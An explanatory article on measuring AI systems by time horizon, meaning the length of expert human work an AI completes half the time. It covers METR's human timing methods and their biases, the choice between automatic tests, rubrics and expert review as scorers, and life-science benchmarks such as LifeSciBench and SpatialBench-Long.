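# Measuring AI on expert scientific work by task length and success rate

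## What task length and success rate measure

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability as a length of human work. To find it, researchers record how long qualified people need for each task in a set, have the AI attempt the same tasks, and work out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with a time horizon of two hours completes most tasks that take a person ten minutes, about half of those that take two hours, and few that take a week. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software and AI research. Some studies of AI in biology now also report expert time and success rates.

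### Why not a percentage

Researchers usually measure an AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by how many the AI gets right. The meaning of a 60% score depends entirely on the tasks, and two benchmarks on which a model scores 60% may have nothing in common. A rise to 70% is no easier to interpret, because the additional tasks the model gets right might be slightly harder than the ones it could already do, or much harder.

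How questions are chosen makes this worse. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that benchmark builders often select tasks that are hard for current models. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were both filtered against the best models of the day. A low score on such a test is partly a result of the filtering. Many benchmark tasks are also artificial and have little economic value.

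Benchmarks also saturate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, and developers then improve them until scores are near 100%, or near whatever ceiling the benchmark's own errors impose. The benchmark then no longer distinguishes one model from another, so researchers move to a harder one, whose scores are on a different scale. Anyone who wanted to compare a model from 2017 with one from 2025 had to judge how much harder the newer tests were, and people's judgments differed.

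Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question and a day-long project on the same scale, even if they come from different benchmarks. Most people also have a sense of what a day of skilled work is. The idea predates METR's paper, in which Kwa and colleagues credit it to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023, Ngo proposed describing AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform most human experts.

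METR also had a reason to vary task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's plain-language summary of the paper, says that agents of the time seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the knowledge for any single step. The best models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR thought this partly explained why models that beat experts on exam questions could not do people's projects for them.

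How long a task takes a human is different from how rare the required skill is. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that someone who knows the method can solve a simple differential equation in about the time most people take to multiply two two-digit numbers, though the equation is harder in some obvious sense. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise and hopes to get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, which Rein admitted is hard to pin down.

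### The terms, with a tax return as the example

A *task* is a self-contained piece of work with instructions, starting material and a standard for the result, such as an accountant producing a correct tax return from a folder of receipts and bank statements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current measurements, also requires that a task cannot be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that someone can understand only if they remember the earlier ones.

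A task's *human time* is how long a qualified person needs to complete it. If several accountants do the same tax return and typically take an hour, its human time is an hour. Each recorded attempt is a *human baseline*. When researchers have no usable recordings, they estimate the human time.

An *agent* is a language model running with tools. Here it can open the folder, use a spreadsheet and fill in the form, taking many steps without help. The *scaffold* is the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop of steps, so any result is a product of both the model and the scaffold.

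The *success rate* is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that the agent completes to the required standard. If it attempts the return eight times and gets it right six times, its success rate is 75%. On other bookkeeping jobs, it might manage 95% on adding up a page of receipts (five minutes for a person), 50% on the return of a small shop (four hours), and 9% on sorting out years of neglected accounts (two working weeks). The *time horizon* of this invented agent is four hours, the human time at which it succeeds half the time. Its *80% horizon*, the human time at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is about 40 minutes. Real data points are scattered, so researchers fit a curve through them.

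A model with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. So some of the uncertainty is about which tasks the model can do, and running it again will not help with those it always fails.

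### Three durations that people confuse

The tax return has a human time of one hour. The agent might finish it in six minutes, which is its *run time*. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. Run time also depends on the setup and on the company that hosts the model, so METR does not publish exact figures for it. A slow agent could run all night on a ten-minute task and still fail, and the long run time would not increase its time horizon.

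How long someone can leave the agent alone is a separate question from its horizon, and depends on how often the agent fails, how serious a failure would be, and whether anybody would notice. At the four-hour horizon in the example, the agent gets half of the small-shop returns wrong, and a person has to find out which ones. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors warned that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the supervision, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To work out the time saved from a horizon, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and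 repairing.

### METR's proposal of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues built their measurement on 170 tasks from three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Human time | A sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Infer from examples how to convert one data format into another, and write a Python script that does it (56 minutes) |
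| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model whose internal table of word representations is in scrambled order (8 hours) |

Most of the tasks come from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Its makers aimed for realistic work more than maximum difficulty, and expected that people with a few years in the relevant field could do most of the tasks. The RE-Bench tasks are open-ended, and a person has eight hours to get the best result possible. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long to be useful for measuring GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the team wrote a new set of tasks, SWAA, made up of single steps that programmers perform all the time. They wrote these before seeing how any model did on them.

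Putting all three groups on one axis made it possible to compare models of very different ability. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which the team added in a later revision, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Rein gave several reasons for the focus on software. METR worries most about risks involving programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and AI developers put much of their effort into those areas. Programs that check code are also much easier to write than programs that check whether a story is good. This ease of checking shaped the tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program scores every task, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. The tasks also require little knowledge of a particular project, whereas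 most professional work requires a lot.

In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In November, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

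### The biology a reader needs

One of the paper's sample tasks is close to the life sciences. It is a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules. This mainly tests computing skill, and biologists' work involves much more than that.

*Computational biology* uses computers to analyse biological data. *Wet-lab* work is work with physical samples and reagents, such as growing cells, extracting DNA and measuring out liquids. Many studies need both, because lab work produces data to analyse.

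Suppose a team wants to know which genes a drug switches on in liver cells. They treat some dishes of cells and leave others alone, extract the RNA (the working copies that a cell makes of the genes it is using), and run it through a sequencing machine. The raw data are text files holding tens of millions of short, unordered strings of the letters A, C, G and T, with some errors. An analyst discards the poor-quality strings, uses a program to match the rest to positions in the human genome, and counts how many fall within each gene. This produces a table with a column for every dish and a row for every gene, or about 20,000 rows if the analyst includes only genes that code for proteins. The analyst then uses statistical tests to identify the genes whose counts differ between treated and untreated dishes by more than chance would explain, correcting for having run thousands of tests at once.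 A few hundred genes may remain. To reach a finding, the analyst still has to work out what these genes have in common, perhaps that many of them help the cell break down toxins.

The table of counts is an *artifact*, a file that a *scorer* can compare with a published one. The scorer is the program, rubric or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The finding is harder to check because it depends on choices about which competent people disagree, such as whether to drop an odd-looking sample.

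A task's length also depends on whether researchers count waiting as human time. The matching step can run for hours while the analyst does something else, and cells can need days to grow. An experiment that takes two weeks by the calendar may contain one day of hands-on work, so researchers could count it as a one-day task or a two-week task.

### Four questions to ask of a result

1. **Whom did the researchers time?** METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, and an AI measured against that person would get a shorter horizon.

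2. **What counted as success?** In follow-up work METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

3. **How did they compute the number?** The choice of success rate alone makes a large difference. In the results of Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the same models.

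4. **Does human time predict AI success in that field?** On the original METR tasks it does so rather well: the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rate. It may not elsewhere. OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, and the price of each job, which ought to be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours. The author of METR's January note still did not know why.

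## Timing the experts

METR gets most of its human times by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. For the original paper, it collected more than 800 of these baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. According to Kwa and colleagues, the participants were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

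### METR's procedure

Participants work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, people and AI get the same instructions, answer field and scorer for each task. METR records each participant's screen and audio so that a reviewer can check for cheating, such as using a forbidden AI tool. Participants can earn one bonus for completing the task and another for being faster than the other participants. Each task typically gets about four attempts.

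METR handled two groups of tasks differently. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a SWAA task that takes two seconds. METR's staff therefore did the SWAA tasks on a custom web page, which started the timer after the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. Everyone had the same eight hours for RE-Bench, so each task has a human time of eight hours by definition. An AI succeeds on a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

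For all other tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If four people complete a task in 30, 40, 60 and 180 minutes, the product is 12,960,000 and its fourth root is 60, so the human time is one hour. The ordinary average would be 77.5 minutes because the slowest time raises it. A fifth person who worked for four hours and failed would change neither figure, because METR leaves failures out.

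Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task vary by ratios, so someone who takes three times as long as usual is about as common as someone who takes a third as long. The geometric mean also predicted the AI models' success better than the ordinary mean. Average times would be about 25% higher with the ordinary mean, according to METR's January note on limitations.

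Some tasks have no usable timings, because nobody attempted them under the proper conditions or too few people succeeded. METR's researchers estimated 21 human times in the original suite, using the times of similar tasks and looser test runs done while checking the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in the later suite of 228 tasks are expert estimates. The share is far higher among long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

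### Timed attempts and estimates

Researchers' estimates of how long a task takes are only somewhat less accurate than timing one person doing it. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) looked at tasks that several people had completed, and at tasks whose length researchers had estimated before anyone completed them under timed conditions. About 80% of single successful attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A single timing of a two-hour task could easily come out at 45 minutes or five hours.

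The advantage of timing experts is that researchers can average several attempts at the same task, which partly cancels out differences between people. On METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.65 of the task's true length 80% of the time. Researchers could also average several experts' estimates, but the experts might all misunderstand the task in the same way.

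A task's "true" length means only the typical time of people who succeed at it. METR could check an estimate only if somebody later completed the task, but it relies on estimates for the tasks that nobody completed under those conditions. The factor of four may therefore not hold for these tasks. A researcher who guesses the length of two-hour tasks well may do worse with 20-hour ones.

Estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, includes contractors' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed people on six of its tasks. The two tasks estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

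Errors in human time estimates distort the measured trend more when they affect only the easy tasks than when they affect all tasks equally. Weak models can do only easy tasks, so if the human times for those tasks are too short, the weak models' horizons are too short as well, and later progress looks faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's own tasks, while the stronger o1 had fairly similar horizons on both (51 and 39 minutes). The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates may explain the difference.

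People use estimates anyway because timing experts is expensive, especially on long tasks. At the engineer's wage that Kwa and colleagues use, $143.61 an hour, having four people each spend a 40-hour week on one task would cost about $23,000. If half of the attempts failed, getting four usable times would cost twice as much. An expert can estimate the time in a few minutes. GeneBench-Pro, a computational biology benchmark, also reports estimated hours.

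A third method is to show experts what the AI produced and ask how long the same work would have taken them. *Kosmos* (2025) describes Edison Scientific's research agent of the same name, which works through a dataset and the relevant literature in repeated cycles, then writes a report of its findings. Collaborating scientists judged that a 20-cycle run was equivalent, on average, to six months of their own research.

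In the questionnaire behind this kind of figure, the scientists first counted the findings in the report that they considered valuable or significant. They then imagined that their lab had received the data on January 1, and estimated how long it would typically take to generate findings like those without AI tools, including reading the literature, coming up with ideas and doing the analyses. They gave this estimate in elapsed calendar time, and separately gave the number of full-time employees they would expect to work on the project.

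The method suits open-ended research, since nobody can set a timed task of making a discovery that no one has thought of yet. But it is the weakest of the three for measuring human time. Someone reading a finished report sees few of the dead ends, and may underestimate how long the work would have taken. Or they may credit the AI with months of work on a question that their lab would have dropped after a week. People who volunteer to try a new tool may also be inclined to like it. Nobody knows how large these errors are.

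Calendar time is also ambiguous. Six months could mean one person working full time or three people doing an afternoon a week between other projects, which is why the question about employees matters. Even a perfect answer would not give a time horizon, because a horizon requires a set of tasks with known human times, including tasks that the AI fails, and the scientists assessed only reports that Kosmos had produced. The "six months of work" from Kosmos is therefore not comparable to the "two hours" from METR.

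### How timing goes wrong

In the original paper, people made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and only 286 succeeded. Dropping the failures discards almost half of the data and makes human times too short. Suppose two people solve a task in three hours, and two others give up after seven. METR would record a human time of three hours, though a typical participant needs longer. An AI that can do the task then gets credit for only three hours of work. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest for long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

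METR had two reasons for dropping failed attempts anyway. First, working out how the chance of success rises with time on a task would have required many more attempts than METR could collect. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. METR's pay scheme made this worse because it rewarded successful baselines, so a contractor who got stuck could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task.

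Survival analysis is a middle way between dropping failed attempts and taking them at face value. Medical researchers use it when patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients lived at least that long. Similarly, a failed seven-hour attempt could count as evidence that the task takes more than seven hours. METR's January note confirms that this would lengthen the human times. However, an attempt that failed because the contractor was bored would still count as evidence of a long task.

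Lack of context, by contrast, lengthens human times, because most contractors start a task without knowing its background. To measure this effect, Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers, who look after the code, with contractors who did not know it. They used five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's own code repositories.

An error message about a missing file took a maintainer five minutes to resolve and a contractor 81 minutes. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Changing a statistical calculation took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed corrections before METR could use it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, though this range is based on only four pairs of times.

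The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. No model completed the commenting task in 30 runs, which is surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one, given what models could do at the time. However, the contractors often had difficulty because they did not know the tools or techniques in the codebase, while the models knew these but had trouble with the wider context that work in a real codebase requires.

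This comparison is small, but it supports METR's advice to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or contractor two hours. An experienced employee might do it in 15 minutes. A biologist who knows how her own lab prepared its samples would presumably also be faster than an outsider who has only the data files.

Even on tasks that need little context, participants spend part of the time getting oriented. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Participants spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another).

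The participants' skill also matters. Kwa and colleagues think theirs were much more skilled than the average software engineer. METR adds in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. There is no single correct skill level to use, but comparing two horizons makes sense only if the people timed for each were similarly skilled.

### How much the errors matter

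METR's usual calculation treats each human time as exact. So did an earlier reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, whose author lacked some of the raw data and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. This later reanalysis covers tasks with few attempts, tasks with only an estimated time, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out.

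Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals on horizons 14% wider. That is a small increase given how far off individual timings can be, partly because the intervals were already wide. Also, when errors on different tasks are independent, much of the error cancels out across a couple of hundred tasks.

Errors that all go the same way do not cancel. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people and found that it moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon would become either 52 minutes or 4 hours 36 minutes. An error that large is plausible, since METR's contractors and maintainers differed by a factor of five or more. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

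Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time should be twice as long, GPT-2's horizon goes from two seconds to four and o3's from 110 minutes to 220, but the number of doublings between them stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks, like the one in the SWE-bench Verified estimates, can change the trend.

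ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger participants on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If so, these participants' faster times would make the harder tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier ones, so the horizons of recent models would be too short and the growth would look too slow. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry about the long tasks whose times are only estimated. If researchers consistently over- or underestimate those times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

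Noise in the human times can also bias the best models' horizons upwards. When researchers time many tasks imprecisely, a disproportionate number of the longest ones only look long because their measured times are too high. In its March analysis, METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR could not rule out anything between no change and a 60% reduction. As a cruder check, METR capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

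This correction and the one for failed attempts would roughly cancel if both central figures were right, but neither figure is precise enough to rely on that. It seems safe to treat the third significant figure of a horizon as meaningless and the second as having little meaning.

### Should AI have to beat 50%, or beat people?

If people fail most of their attempts at a long task, it is also unclear why an AI should have to succeed half the time before the task counts towards its horizon.

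*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that uses METR's own baselines, argues against judging AI models by a fixed 50% success rate, because people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. A curve through METR's human data gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks and, if extended, about 3% on month-long tasks. Few would call a person incompetent for missing a standard that other people miss too. If people cannot maintain 50% on ever longer tasks, the author argues, an AI could be better than people at every length and still have a finite time horizon.

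The essay's author proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than people. This is the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses that of the human participants. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours but remained more reliable than METR's participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. By this measure, AI progress looks much faster, with a doubling time of 1.9 months compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

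Part of that speed comes from how the AI and human success curves cross. AI models did better than people on short tasks, but their success rates fell more steeply as tasks got longer. On a logarithmic time axis, the crossing point equals the AI's lead at the short end divided by the difference in steepness. As the AI's curve flattens towards the human one, that difference approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit. The author sees this as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, ending when AI outperforms people at all task lengths.

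It also means that a small change in the human curve can have a huge effect. Under the measured baselines, Claude Opus 4.5 had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That horizon drops to 35.9 minutes in a calculation in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which assumes that properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

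METR objects that its participants' success rates are a poor guide to what people can do. Computed as it is for an AI, the participants' 50% horizon is only about 1.5 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, which, taken literally, would mean that AI had far surpassed skilled professionals by then. But Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours, the longest METR was willing to pay participants to work on a task. They think 1.5 hours is artificially low because so many people guessed or gave up when another task looked more profitable. Some also attempted tasks outside their expertise, which an employer would have given to someone else.

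The essay's author accepts that the baselines are weak, but prefers comparing AI with imperfect human data to using a percentage unconnected to human performance. The author also argues that the baselines affect the date when AI overtakes people much less than they affect any one model's horizon. With the measured human success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks, the projected date was September 2026. Assuming a rate of 50% moved it to December 2026, and assuming 80% moved it to April 2027.

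Those dates are closer together than one might expect, but all three depend on a curve fitted to a small number of models and on extending the human curve far beyond the tasks people attempted. The essay is right that 50% is not a human standard. But the measure it proposes instead depends most on how often people succeed at very long tasks, which is what METR's baselines are least informative about. Better evidence would have to come from people with the right expertise and a good reason to persist at tasks that take days.

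## Deciding whether the AI succeeded

To calculate a time horizon, researchers need to know how long the tasks take humans and which ones the AI completed. Programs usually score software tasks. Much of what scientists do can't be scored by a program, so researchers also use published results, rubrics and experts' opinions. Whether the same work passes can depend on which scoring method they use.

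### Kinds of scorer

Researchers can use a program to score tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Software benchmarks typically run the AI's code against tests, each of which checks one behaviour. In biology, a program can check a number, a gene name or a DNA sequence. Programs score quickly, cheaply and consistently, which matters a lot when researchers run hundreds of tasks several times each.

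If the AI is reanalysing existing data, researchers can compare its result with the published one. In the drug experiment described earlier, they could compare the AI's list of switched-on genes with the original team's. A program can also make this comparison if the AI has to answer in fixed terms. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark that uses data from single cells, is scored this way. Its scorer accepts synonyms and any method of reaching the answer, but it fails any answer that includes something biologically incompatible with the data.

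Rubrics suit critiques, experimental plans and recommendations, where a good answer must meet many criteria but can be worded in many ways. Experts write the rubric once, and a person or a language model applies it to every answer. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has an AI extend or modify published wet-lab protocols in 149 tasks, and a language model grades each answer one criterion at a time. The paper compared two grader models and found no significant difference in their scores. Nobody carries out the modified protocols, so one that scores well might still fail in the lab.

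For some work, nobody can write down the criteria in advance, so experts have to judge the result as they would a colleague's. In November, for example, METR researchers scored evaluations that AI models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Expert judgement is closest to the standard that real work has to meet, but it is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree.

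### METR's comparison of automatic tests and human review

METR has twice judged the same code in two ways to measure how much the choice of scorer matters. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. METR first ran tests that the developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent could not see. It then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand to judge whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work.

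The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts that METR reviewed was good enough to accept. Only four of those 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

A 38% pass rate is roughly what one would expect on tasks of this length, given the time horizon of about an hour that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So these tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard, and the drop came from the stricter standard. That standard was very strict because both projects are large and mature and demand thorough testing and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the developers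 took to do the tasks. Someone who wanted a quick script for their own use might have been happy with the code as it was.

Four attempts is also a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing attempts were acceptable, METR would have had about a 6% chance of finding no acceptable attempts among the four.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found that the figure was about half. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how noisy expert judgement can be.

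METR corrected for this noise by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the success rates from automatic tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code about as often as good human code, which is plausible but hard to check.

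The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and better models may have narrowed the gap since.

A constant gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may have little effect on the trend in time horizons, so it matters whether the gap is growing. In METR's data, the pass rate on the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, which suggests that the tests also exaggerate progress. But this evidence is weak, and the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

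Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

### LifeSciBench: two numbers from one set of answers

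*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) is an example of rubric scoring in biology. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with a PhD and experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. A model gets the task and any accompanying files, may search the internet, and gives a single answer without asking questions.

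One task asks for a critical review of a study of liver disease. The study estimated people's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA and concluded that the disease speeds up ageing in the liver. The rubric has 11 criteria worth 68 points in total: 18 for problems with the age estimate, 24 for problems with the data cleaning and adjustment, and 26 for problems with the way duplicate measurements were combined.

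Suppose an AI finds all the problems with the age estimate and the data cleaning, but none with the handling of duplicates. It earns 42 of the 68 points, a score of 0.62, which is below the passing threshold of 0.70, so it fails the task. If it also notices that averaging certain duplicates biases the age estimate, it earns seven more points and passes with a score of 0.72.

The *normalized score* for the whole benchmark is the average of these task scores. Each task counts equally, however many points its rubric has. The *task pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the AI scores at least 0.70. If an AI scored 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20 on five tasks, its normalized score would be 0.58 and its pass rate 40%. These results are close to those of the best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

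| Model | Normalized score | Task pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's normalized score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate is 40% higher. A few extra points make little difference to an average score, but they can lift many answers over the passing threshold. Even so, on 109 tasks GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20% of the time.

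The pass rate also depends on where the benchmark's makers put the threshold. In the example with five tasks, a threshold of 0.60 would raise the pass rate to 60%, and a threshold of 0.80 would lower it to 20%. An answer can also pass despite serious errors. An AI could miss the liver rubric's most valuable criterion, worth 12 points, and still score 0.82.

Liu and colleagues graded the answers automatically. Independent experts then scored some of them using the same rubrics, but the paper gives no figures for how closely the two sets of scores agreed. This omission is notable because OpenAI is using the benchmark to compare its own models with competitors' models.

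LifeSciBench doesn't record how long experts need for its tasks, so researchers can't calculate a time horizon from it. It does count steps of reasoning or decision-making, about four per task, but a step could take a minute or a day.

The success rate also has no human baseline, which makes 36.1% hard to interpret. Reviewers checked every task, and each task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. But it is much easier to agree with a list of 25 points than to come up with all of them unprompted. A good scientist who had never seen the rubric might well fail some of these tasks.

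### Why the right answer is hard to fix in science

It is difficult to ensure that an answer key in biology is right. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) introduce SpatialBench-Long, a benchmark in which agents draw conclusions from data about where in a tissue each gene is active. They found that the same data can support several valid conclusions, and that some published conclusions don't hold up when someone else analyses the data.

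Success is hard to judge partly because a task can have several valid methods. In the drug experiment, analysts who drop the odd-looking sample would get a different list of genes from those who keep it. A scorer that accepts only the published list would fail some analysts for a reasonable decision.

The published result may also be wrong. If a benchmark took its answer key from a paper with mistakes like those in the liver study, an AI would have to repeat the mistakes to pass.

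Diks and colleagues treated published conclusions only as candidate answers. They repeated the analyses, had scientists review the tasks, and read attempts by several AI models to find flaws in the questions and the answer key. They dropped the many conclusions that did not reproduce reliably. In the 24 remaining tasks, an agent must choose its answer from a fixed vocabulary, for example by stating which processes are more or less active in one part of a tumour. A program then checks whether the answer exactly matches the key.

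This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the scorer still rejects valid conclusions that nobody anticipated, as Diks and colleagues acknowledge. Dropping the unclear cases also makes the benchmark less like ordinary research, where scientists don't know beforehand which questions their data can answer.

Another solution is to create synthetic data. According to Liu and colleagues, GeneBench, a benchmark in genomics and quantitative biology, uses data designed so that only one path leads to the correct answer. This makes the answer certain, but the data are realistic only to the extent that the benchmark's makers understand what goes wrong in real experiments.

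Rubrics can give credit for good work that ends in the wrong conclusion, but evaluators still need a reliable answer to check the conclusion against. Diks and colleagues wrote rubrics for the key decisions in each analysis and had four language models use them to grade 792 attempts. The graders agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their scores. Attempts that reached the right conclusion had an average rubric score of 72%, compared with 46% for the others. But only 34% of the top-scoring tenth of attempts reached the right conclusion. Close agreement between graders is poor evidence that an answer is correct, because they can all give high scores to the same plausible but mistaken analysis.

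### Settings that change the success rate

Diks and colleagues ran each agent three times on each of the 24 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called Pi, succeeded in 4 of 72 runs (5.6%). It solved 4 of the 24 tasks (17%) at least once, but none in a majority of runs. Counting a task as solved after one success in three makes sense if someone can easily recognise the right answer, as a programmer can by running the code, but a biologist with three conflicting conclusions about a tumour may have no quick way to tell which one to believe.

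An agent may also be able to submit several answers in one run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised success rates by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on that exam was 9.3 points when the researchers didn't tell the model whether each answer was right and 25.2 points when they did, but scientists can rarely get such feedback.

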